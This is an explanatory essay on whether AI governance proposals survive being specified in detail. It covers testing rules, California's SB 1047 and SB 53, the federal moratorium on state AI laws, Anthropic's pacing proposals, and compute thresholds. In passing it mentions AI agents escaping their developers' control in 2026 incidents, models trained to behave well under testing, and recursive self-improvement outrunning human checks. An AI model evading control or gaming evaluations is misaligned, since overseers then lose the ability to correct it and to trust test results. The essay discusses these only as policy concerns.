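# How AI governance proposals hold up when their mechanisms are specified

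## The objection, and what a proposal has to specify

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements meant to control how people build and use AI systems. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the word "proposal" to anything that seeks to gain AI's benefits and reduce its risks by governing development or deployment. This definition covers proposals as modest as a company's promise to filter its model's output and as ambitious as a binding limit on what anyone may train.

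Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The frontier advances, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today. A developer trains such a model by running a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it performs well on its training data. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that computation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, 10,000 chips running for 100 days, each at 40 per cent of a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is useful to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do. They can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training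 compute above which a rule applies.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A model writes code, runs experiments or prepares training data for the next model, which may then do the same work better. In the partial form, people direct the work and models do parts of it. In "full" recursive self-improvement, the cycle runs with almost no human involvement, which worries people largely because each round could leave less time to check the previous round's results.

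### One sentence, many decisions

"Test dangerous models before release" is too incomplete to follow as an instruction, though few people would disagree with the idea. The tests are meant to find out which models are dangerous, so the rule needs another way to choose which models to test. It also has to specify who runs the tests, because the developer's own staff, a contractor the developer pays, and a government laboratory have different reasons to look hard. It has to specify whether testers get the same access as a paying customer or get the model with its safeguards switched off. Testers also need a list of dangers and a result that counts as failure for each. "Helps with a biological weapon" could mean that the model supplies any relevant fact, or that it gives a novice materially more help than a library would.

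A proposal that requires a test before release also has to define "release". The definition has to settle whether a preview for a hundred selected customers counts, and whether a small update to a model that passed last month does. Internal use is a harder case. If a developer uses an unreleased model to work on its successor, a test before release comes after the event that people who fear recursive self-improvement most want to catch.

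The sentence also omits what happens after a bad result. The developer might have to publish the result, fix the fault, delay the release, or abandon the model, and a minister or a court might be able to overrule that order. As written, the sentence is satisfied by a company whose employees run a few tests in the week before launch, and also by a country whose state laboratory holds every large model for a year.

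### Three claims inside one objection

The implementation objection is the claim that a proposal loses its appeal once someone specifies its incentives, its enforcement and its mechanism (the duties, checks, decisions and penalties through which it would take effect). People who raise it may mean any of three things.

The cost claim is that specifying a mechanism reveals burdens its supporters had not counted. Testing takes months, needs scarce specialists and exposes trade secrets. This claim can be entirely true of a proposal that is still worth adopting. The failure claim, which is more severe, is that the mechanism, once specified, would not do what its supporters want. If the tests cannot pick out the dangerous models, or if a developer can train a model to behave well under test, then testing achieves nothing, and may be worse than no testing if it leads the public to relax. A supporter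 then has to redesign the mechanism or give it up. The disagreement claim is that the supporters wanted different things and could agree only while nobody had written the rule down. Some wanted a formality that would reassure customers, and others wanted a power to stop the most capable models. They have to bargain over this difference, because better engineering would not resolve it.

Much confusion comes from offering evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. For example, a licence could work even if it cost a company fifty million dollars, and two groups of supporters could want different rules even if either rule would work.

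### What any mechanism has to answer

Six questions cover most of what a proposal leaves open when it exists only as an idea.

1. Whom does the rule cover? "AI companies" might mean a handful of frontier developers, or also the cloud providers that rent them chips and the firms that adapt a finished model.
2. What can anyone observe? An overseer could look at chip purchases, training compute, test results or a company's internal records, and these are evidence of quite different things.
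3. Who decides? Somebody has to read the evidence and rule on it, and a scientific panel, a minister and a company's own board will not rule alike.
4. What does the rule limit? It could be training, use inside the company, sale to customers, or publication of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it.
5. Why would anyone comply? A company will weigh what it gains from a violation against the penalty and the chance of getting caught.
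6. What happens across borders? Developers can move, customers can buy from abroad, and a rival state may carry on with whatever the rule forbids at home.

The answers depend on one another. Suppose a pause, meaning a halt to specified development until some date or condition, limits training runs, but its overseers can observe only finished products. They would learn of a violation after the trained model existed, when even a severe penalty would be of limited use. Narayanan and colleagues make the general point that the actors who govern must be able to use the tools a proposal gives them.

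Their own scheme for comparing proposals is coarser, but it usefully starts with purpose. They ask why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, and they regard a goal without means as "merely an aspiration" and means without a stated goal as a prescription with no clear purpose. From the answers they extract assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the proposal to succeed, and sort them under three further questions: which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, who receives tasks and is able to carry them out, and whether the tools would achieve the objectives. When several proposals share an assumption, a government has good reason to spend money on it early, because the spending will be useful whichever proposal is adopted. Across five American proposals they found broad reliance on skilled staff and on established processes and frameworks, but no consensus about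 which techniques reduce risk best. They left out the question of when to govern because proposals rarely discuss the order in which their measures should come. That gap in the proposals matters, because a rule works differently in practice if it takes effect before there are staff who can apply it.

Two of the five cases call for outside scrutiny of models but mean different things by it. One is "Zero Trust AI Governance", a framework published in August 2023 by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups. The other is the approach to frontier risk that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set out that October. In OpenAI's version, as Narayanan and colleagues describe it, the company's developers and outside testers probe the model, and company teams and a joint board with Microsoft govern its development. Formal decisions apply to deployment rather than to earlier training. In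 the civil society version, developers must demonstrate compliance before and after deployment, and independent auditors with full access to data and to the model's programming interface publish their findings. Someone who supports "testing" could therefore mean either arrangement. An answer to "who decides?" can also be fragile when it depends on one company's organisation chart. OpenAI's proposal gave the work of aligning very capable systems to a Superalignment team, which the company later disbanded.

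### Four proposals under examination

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford University, give the most systematic statement of the objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They took the four measures that dominated American debate in 2023 and asked whether compliance with each was possible and whether it would reduce the harm the measure targeted. They define technical feasibility as the availability of agreed engineering methods for doing what a rule demands, and institutional feasibility as the executive branch's capacity to develop the rule and carry it out.

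| Proposal | What it would require | Government review or approval | Applies before release | A difficulty that Guha and colleagues raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or deployers give the public information about a system | No | No | Some of the information may be impossible to collect |
| Registration | Developers or deployers give regulators information about qualifying systems | Limited | Yes | The criteria for registration may not track risk |
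| Licensing | Developers meet set criteria before they build or deploy certain systems | Yes | Yes | Standards are hard to write without knowing how people will use the model |
| Auditing | Auditors verify that a system meets rules or standards | Yes | No | No agency is well placed to audit, and outside auditors may lack independence |

Licensing is the best example of this method. A car regulator can design a crash test because it knows roughly how cars crash. But a general-purpose model has no single use, so a regulator who must approve it in advance has to write a standard for tasks nobody has thought of yet. Developers also change their models constantly, partly to fix faults, so the regulator must say how large a change requires a new licence. If every change requires one, companies will leave known faults in place while they wait, but if almost none does, the model in use will become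 less and less like the one that was approved. Guha and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration already faces this problem with medical devices, having approved more than 500 that use AI by October 2022. The agency has begun to explore plans under which one approval covers specified later changes. Guha and colleagues doubt that its approach and timelines would suit frontier models, but the example suggests that the problem calls for careful drafting and doesn't necessarily rule out licensing.

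A shortage of staff is harder to solve by drafting a proposal more carefully. Fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022, according to a figure that Guha and colleagues cite. A new agency would compete for the same few people as the many bodies that already regulate AI in medicine, credit, housing and employment.

Two further ideas in the essay correspond closely to the failure and disagreement claims. "Regulatory mismatch" occurs when a rule does little about the harm that prompted it, even if everyone obeys it. The essay's example is restricting large open models, whose weights anyone can download, to defend against biological weapons. An attacker could use smaller or proprietary models instead, and inspecting the laboratories that synthesise genetic material might do more good. The essay's assessment of how much 2023 models would help an attacker is now old,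 and the case for restricting models may be stronger than it was. However large the risk, a supporter still has to show that the restriction would make the weapon harder to obtain.

The other idea is "value conflict". An auditor checking whether a system treats groups unequally needs to know who belongs to which group, but privacy rules discourage collecting those data. For example, when a presidential order required American agencies to assess their programmes for racial equity, 21 of 25 reported that data problems impeded the work. Guha and colleagues argue that the more concrete a rule becomes, the more such conflicts it will expose, and that some goals cannot be met together.

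Some of this trouble arises because the essay deals with proposals that try to secure privacy, fairness, accuracy, safety and national competitiveness at once. A rule aimed only at catastrophic harm from a few frontier models would have fewer goals to reconcile, but it would still face some conflict. Guha and colleagues observe that fear of catastrophe may be a reason to close models off, while outsiders can detect bias more easily in open ones. They add that a licence only large companies can afford protects those companies from competitors, which may explain some of the industry's enthusiasm for licensing.

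They still see a role for government. They recommend that developers and users report harmful incidents to a public body, as airlines and drug makers do, and that an oversight board supervise private auditors. They also warn legislatures against avoiding the difficulty by enacting only general principles. A vague law leaves companies and officials to choose between privacy and fairness, or between speed and caution.

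Supporters of a moratorium on advanced AI have raised this objection themselves. In 2023, well before the 2026 calls to slow frontier development, some of them complained that nobody can meaningfully agree or disagree with a policy that has no details. People were arguing for and against "a pause" without having settled what it would include, when and how it would work, or what anyone should do next. No one could monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it, and a company or country that stopped alone would give an advantage to less careful rivals. These supporters therefore argued for starting work on a slower, better-specified pause. They wanted governments to build the capacity to monitor large systems, settle their legal power to forbid some of them, and set a timetable for an international body that could reject a dangerous model.

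### The arithmetic of many approvals

The worry that good ideas fail in execution is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is *Implementation* (1973), in which the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky followed a project of the US Economic Development Administration in Oakland, California. The agency meant to create permanent jobs for minority workers by paying for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, which a private company would use and staff. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), the money was available, local people seemed supportive and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky called the causes "prosaic and everyday": many participants had to give approvals, and agreements had to hold after they were reached.

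They generalised with a simple model. If a programme needs *n* approvals, each with an independent chance *p* of coming through, the chance that all of them do is *p*^*n*. With 20 approvals at 95 per cent each, that is about 36 per cent, and the odds fall below even at the fourteenth step. For a 90 per cent chance of getting through all 20, each step would need to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. A testing law could easily have 20 steps, so it might fail even if every participant sincerely favoured it. The steps would include the statute, the budget, the hiring, the definition of a covered model, the developers' reports, the access agreements, the choice of tests and the appeals.

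This calculation proves less than it seems to. Alexander (1989) tested the model in *Improbable Implementation* and found that its result depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of implementation. The assumption that most distorts the result is that the steps are independent. Suppose each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, and officials may retry a failed step once with the same chance. Each step then succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and all 20 succeed about 95 per cent of the time. If negotiators instead bundle the 20 approvals into five packages, each with a 95 per cent chance, the figure is 77 per cent. Approvals also influence one another, because an agency that sees four others sign has a reason to sign too. Alexander suggested that successful implementation may even require such dependence between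 organisations. O'Toole thinks that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland story after the fact, and calls their claim to have founded a new field dubious.

The argument still holds as design advice. A mechanism in which every step must succeed and no one may retry is fragile, even when everyone involved supports it. The 36 per cent figure should not be quoted as a forecast for any AI law.

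### Compared with what?

The standard reply to the implementation objection comes from economics. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticised what he called the nirvana approach, in which an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one, finds a gap and concludes that the existing arrangement is inefficient. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticising the economist Kenneth Arrow. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare real institutions, all of them flawed, and choose the available one that seemed likely to come closest to the ideal.

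Demsetz thought the nirvana approach especially prone to three fallacies, and all three appear in arguments for AI rules. "The grass is always greener" would be inferring that a government laboratory must test models well because companies test their own badly. "The free lunch" would be a testing regime planned without allowing for staff or delays. "The people could be different" describes any mechanism that works only if developers volunteer bad news about their own products. So far Demsetz supports the objector, since he wrote against reformers who could point to a market failure but whose solution existed only in theory.

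But the same standard applies to critics of a proposal. Someone who shows that evaluators miss some dangerous behaviour, and concludes that evaluation is not worth having, has compared real evaluation with perfect evaluation. They should compare it with a specific account of what would happen otherwise. Having no new rule is also a mechanism, with its own answers to the six questions. Existing agencies cover AI in their own sectors. Elsewhere, developers decide when a model is safe enough to sell, under whatever pressure their competitors exert. Outsiders see mostly what developers choose to publish. Critics seldom write these answers out, so inaction looks simpler than it is and its drawbacks look smaller. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), which reprints the key passage, rightly cautions that the argument does not show every policy to be harmful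 or self-defeating.

The reply answers many versions of the cost claim, because a proposal's cost counts against it only when compared with the cost of the alternative. It only partly answers the failure claim. Testing that catches half of the dangerous models may well be better than catching none, but if testing catches none and officials announce that the models are safe, doing nothing would have been better. Determining which case applies requires evidence about the particular mechanism.

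Demsetz's method does little to answer the disagreement claim, because it presupposes an ideal against which to measure every option. Someone who cares most about catastrophic misuse and someone who cares most about bias and open research could accept the same facts about a licensing scheme and compare it honestly with the same alternatives, yet one could rank it best and the other worst. Guha and colleagues thought such disagreement might lead Congress to do nothing about AI, as it had done nothing about comprehensive privacy legislation for a decade.

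## What happens to support when the details are written down

If the implementation objection is right that support for testing or slowing AI depends on vagueness, that support should shrink when supporters try to work out how a rule would operate, or when a legislature publishes a text. Psychologists have tried to produce a similar effect in experiments, and since 2024 American politicians have turned three popular ideas about AI into written proposals.

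### Asking people to explain a policy

The best-known experiments are in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013). They built on the illusion of explanatory depth, the finding that people think they understand how a toilet or a combination lock works until someone asks them to explain it. The researchers suspected that strong political opinions rest on the same illusion, so that trying to explain a policy would weaken people's opinions about it.

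For their first experiment, Fernbach and colleagues recruited 198 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated their understanding of six policies, including a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and a national flat tax, on a seven-point scale. They then explained how two of the policies worked and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45. A subgroup of 87 also gave their position before and after explaining, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). The average extremity of their positions, measured as distance from the midpoint of 4, fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale of 0 to 3. The other 111 participants gave a position only after explaining, and their average extremity was 1.19. This comparison matters because people who have just given a poor explanation may feel obliged to soften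 a position they have already stated, and this second group had not stated one.

The second experiment tested whether any kind of reflection would do the same. Of 112 participants, 47 explained mechanisms and 65 listed their reasons for holding their view. Only the first group became more moderate, though the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. In the third experiment, 92 participants received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, refuse or donate to an advocacy group. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

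These results did not hold up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and ran replications of the third with 343. They registered their plans in advance to avoid choosing an analysis to fit the data. Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. None of the key effects reached statistical significance. FORRT's database entry on the original paper, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists one further failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. That study found more extreme positions among people who had articulated their understanding, the opposite of the original effect.

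The effect may still exist for some issues. Other experiments found that explaining made people's views less extreme on issues they judge by consequences, but not where they held a protected value, meaning one they refuse to trade against anything else. AI rules could involve either kind of issue. Someone may judge a testing law by its consequences but treat human control over machines as non-negotiable.

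Even a successful replication would not be enough to support the implementation objection, because views can become less extreme without support falling. Suppose 60 people rate a testing law at 6 and 40 rate it at 2. If explaining the law moves everyone one point towards the middle, extremity halves, but 60 people still favour the law and 40 oppose it. The participants also relied on what they already knew, without being told what cap and trade would cost or how an agency would enforce it, so the experiments do not test the cost claim. On present evidence, explaining a policy makes people less confident in their knowledge but does not reliably change what they want.

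### Polls with and without a price

Polls show that most Americans are uneasy about AI, but they reveal little about which mechanisms people would accept. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 per cent said that AI is developing too fast. Someone who holds that view could favour a pause, a tax, stricter testing or no new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a November NBC exit poll which found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on the vote of more than half of those asked. That question combines fear of rogue software with annoyance about data centres and their electricity use. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin) cites support for a more specific measure. About three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing even before the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped their developers'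 control.

To test the cost claim, a pollster would show one random group the rule alone and another the rule with its cost and penalties, then compare their answers. A third group should read about the drawbacks of having no rule because, as Demsetz argued, the choice is between two flawed arrangements.

A cruder comparison comes from 2024 polling on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce asked voters a question that mentioned a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for start-ups, and companies leaving the state. More respondents opposed the bill than supported it. The bill's supporters commissioned polls that described safety testing, and these found large majorities in favour. The Chamber's wording was slanted, since by then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Still, the contrast suggests that support for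 an unfamiliar bill can change a lot depending on how its mechanism is described to voters. It doesn't show how voters would respond to an accurate account of the costs.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The first version required developers to determine, before training a covered model, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. A developer that could not rule them out had to adopt safeguards, including the means to shut the model down completely. It also had to certify its compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

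| | First text, February 2024 | Text sent to the governor, August 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar capability | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
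| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Small board within an existing agency | Existing emergency office, which receives incident reports |
| Grounds for a fine | Violation of the act | Mostly actual harm or an imminent threat | Failure to publish, report or follow the framework |

Each amendment addressed a specific complaint. The cost floor addressed concerns from start-ups and universities that ordinary models would soon pass the compute threshold. The change to the shutdown duty was for developers who publish their models' weights and cannot shut down copies that other people run. In August, partly at the request of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. They replaced "reasonable assurance"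 of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. They also largely limited the attorney general's fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent.

These concessions gained little support from the industry. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI publicly opposed the amended bill the same week. Google and Meta remained opposed, and Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress urged its rejection. Support in the legislature remained strong. The state senate had passed a stricter version in May by 32 votes to 1, and both chambers passed the amended one by wide margins.

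Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Taken literally, he was claiming that the rule would fail, because it would miss part of the danger and give the public false confidence. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, whose coverage also depends on training compute and company size. That law kept the threshold he had criticised but dropped most of the burden on developers.

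SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped its shutdown duty, its general duty of reasonable care, and the yearly outside audits in its final text. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, SB 53 required developers to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers, with fines for violations. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said that SB 1047's failure had taught useful lessons.

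Organised opposition from the companies that would have borne the costs explains most of this history. There is little sign that the public or the legislature turned against the bill after learning of those costs. If the companies had opposed it mainly for the details they complained about, removing those details should have won over more than one of them. People who wanted AI to be safe also disagreed with each other. Some academics thought that any duty on the original developer would discourage open research, and Newsom said he preferred to regulate uses rather than models, an objection that no amendment to the compute threshold could meet.

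California's later plans also count against the idea that detail alone defeated the bill. According to Wiblin, who supports the plan, Newsom's government recommended in autumn 2026 that the state be able to order an AI model shut down in an emergency, that independent evaluators provide continuous oversight, and that there be a legal power to cap the computing a company devotes to AI research done by AI. These measures are stricter than the ones Newsom had vetoed. They are still recommendations to a legislature and have not yet gone through amendment, but politicians became more willing to accept a strict mechanism after AI agents had done some of the things the earlier bill's supporters feared.

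### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025, AI companies wanted to avoid fifty different state laws, so they asked for one national standard, which was a popular idea. House Republicans responded with a clause in President Trump's large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. But the clause set no national standard to replace those laws.

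In a June 2025 opinion article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy (summarised in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known the clause was in it and would otherwise have voted no.

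The Senate's procedure then forced the moratorium's supporters to add details. They were using a budget process that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures unrelated to federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so a state would have to choose between its AI laws and the funds. Forty state attorneys general had already objected, and 17 Republican governors joined them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitation of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. The exceptions applied only to laws that placed no undue burden on AI. She soon withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

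That tally exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost, but of the three cases this is the one where the text did the most to destroy support. Companies would have gained from the moratorium, while the states would have lost powers and possibly money, and their governors and attorneys general could organise quickly. The slogan had also attracted two groups with opposite aims, one that wanted strong federal rules in place of a patchwork and one that wanted as few rules as possible. A clause that only abolished state law satisfied the second group, but it gave the first no federal rules and made clear that the two had agreed only on the slogan.

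Late in 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Kleinman criticised the attempt in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft that tried to add the missing federal rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI, while states could still regulate its use. In exchange, the largest developers would publish safety plans and submit to an audit every six months. The original 2025 clause failed once its details were specified, but the more detailed 2026 draft gained a Democratic co-author. It still has to satisfy people who consider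 its federal rules too weak, and by the end of the year Wiblin was hearing in Washington that Congress would not override state AI laws before the new members arrived.

### "Pace the frontier"

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among democratic governments and companies, and then coordination with authoritarian states. OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators, and at the end of the month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, called for similar steps.

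Agreement at this level committed the signatories to little. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied within days that the proposals had "the vague shape of a good idea" but failed in the details. Amodei had compared his evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and Karpf pointed out that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Two months later Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still found a "fragile consensus" around an idea that nobody had defined. He thought the vagueness let opponents attack supporters for measures the supporters did not want, and let supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

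The first draft bill to emerge from Anthropic omitted the idea. On 16 October Politico reported that the company was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, and Anthropic confirmed it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms. Developers would have to test their frontier models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluators, whom they could pay as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to act, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.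 The bill would also override some state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says these are laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, subjects that make up much of SB 53.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and credited the company with offering more than its rivals had. He also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced that summer, especially in its emergency shutdown power and officials' authority to write further rules. He could see a respectable motive for limiting these powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. The newsletter thezvi collected harsher reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, including Nathan Calvin's. He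 read the draft as making it harder than under existing law for a court to restrict a dangerous model, because judges would have to consider the harm to the developer and states could not use their own powers.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a statement that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described the draft bill as a translation of a framework Anthropic had published in June, and said the bill left out some measures the company wanted. He wrote that the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. He promised to revise the section on state laws, and defended the risk threshold by saying it came directly from California law.

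The numbers do come from the California law, but the law uses them for another purpose. In SB 53, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion define the catastrophes for which a developer must make and publish plans. In the draft, they set the conditions under which a government could stop a model at all. A threshold that high is easy to defend when it limits paperwork to the worst dangers, but applied to an emergency power, it means officials must wait until they can show that a disaster of that size is imminent.

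On 30 November Amodei published five principles for federal legislation, in an essay that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called an early outline. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) report their content:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
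2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit outside assessors with access close to an employee's.
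4. **A speed limit.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** The government could block training or use when a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Amodei added that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Compared with the October draft, the outline would let officials act on an "unacceptable" risk without waiting for an imminent catastrophe, and it would give states much more freedom. It is also much less specific, with no number attached to "unacceptable" or to the limits in the fifth principle.

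The reception was cool, though Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, exaggerates in calling it chilly everywhere outside Anthropic. The newsletter thezvi supported the principles on state law and liability but doubted that risk assessments would bind a company determined to evade them, arguing that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, gathered objections from people who wanted the measures to go further. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed to ban superintelligent AI, answered that "laws are better" than blog posts. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the measures would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that nobody can reliably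 judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Bullock liked the essay but distrusted Anthropic. He charged that the company had used its influence to support only one federal bill, the October draft, which did none of the sensible things Amodei now described. He did not accept that the draft had been a mistake, and he predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong federal and state legislation. Cimino's statement predates this charge and answers only part of it. It explains why a draft written before the November essay lacked a speed limit. But the June framework had called for a strong federal law before Congress overrode the states, and Cimino does not explain why the company offered to let Congress override them in return for a weaker one.

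Bullock's claim about federal bills is narrower than his conclusion that all of Anthropic's past lobbying fits a company seeking as little oversight as possible. That conclusion has to account for the company's endorsement of SB 53 and Amodei's public opposition to the 2025 moratorium. Neither position would have burdened Anthropic much, but both favoured more oversight than some of its competitors wanted. It is also easier to test the company's intentions than to infer them. Bullock proposed that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so it could also lobby for such a bill.

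In this case the coalition had never agreed. Casar, Yoon, Westover and Sheffield wanted a ban, a much slower pace or a different method, and the word "pacing" had been vague enough to include them. They did not start out supporting Amodei's plan and then abandon it when they learned its drawbacks. The claim that support falls when people learn a plan's drawbacks has barely been tested, because no published text specifies what pacing would require of a company or what the country would give up. Industry clearly influenced the October draft, since a company that would have to obey the law wrote it, but that company was among those calling for regulation.

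Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill if the party agrees on one and can get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Supporters will therefore have to bargain with members who have never endorsed pacing and who will probably want something like the protection from state laws that Anthropic's draft offered.

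## Deciding which companies and models are covered

Any bill that the next Congress negotiates will have to specify which companies and models it covers. Much existing law leaves this undefined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines places that have no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union as a whole. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in the study never define general-purpose AI. Most of the definitions are in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least.

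A law aimed at frontier models can set its scope by how much computation went into a model, what the model can do in tests, or how large its developer is.

| Line drawn by | What someone must know | When they can know it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Capable models that were cheap to train |
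| Measured capability | Test results for each danger | Late in training or afterwards | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Developer's size | Revenue or spending | At any time, from the accounts | Well-funded newcomers with no sales |

### Counting the computation

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers it chooses in advance:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of one. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4, for a total of 6 operations per parameter for each token.

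For example, training a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would finish in about 35 days. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use, so a model with a trillion parameters can take less compute to train than one with 400 billion.

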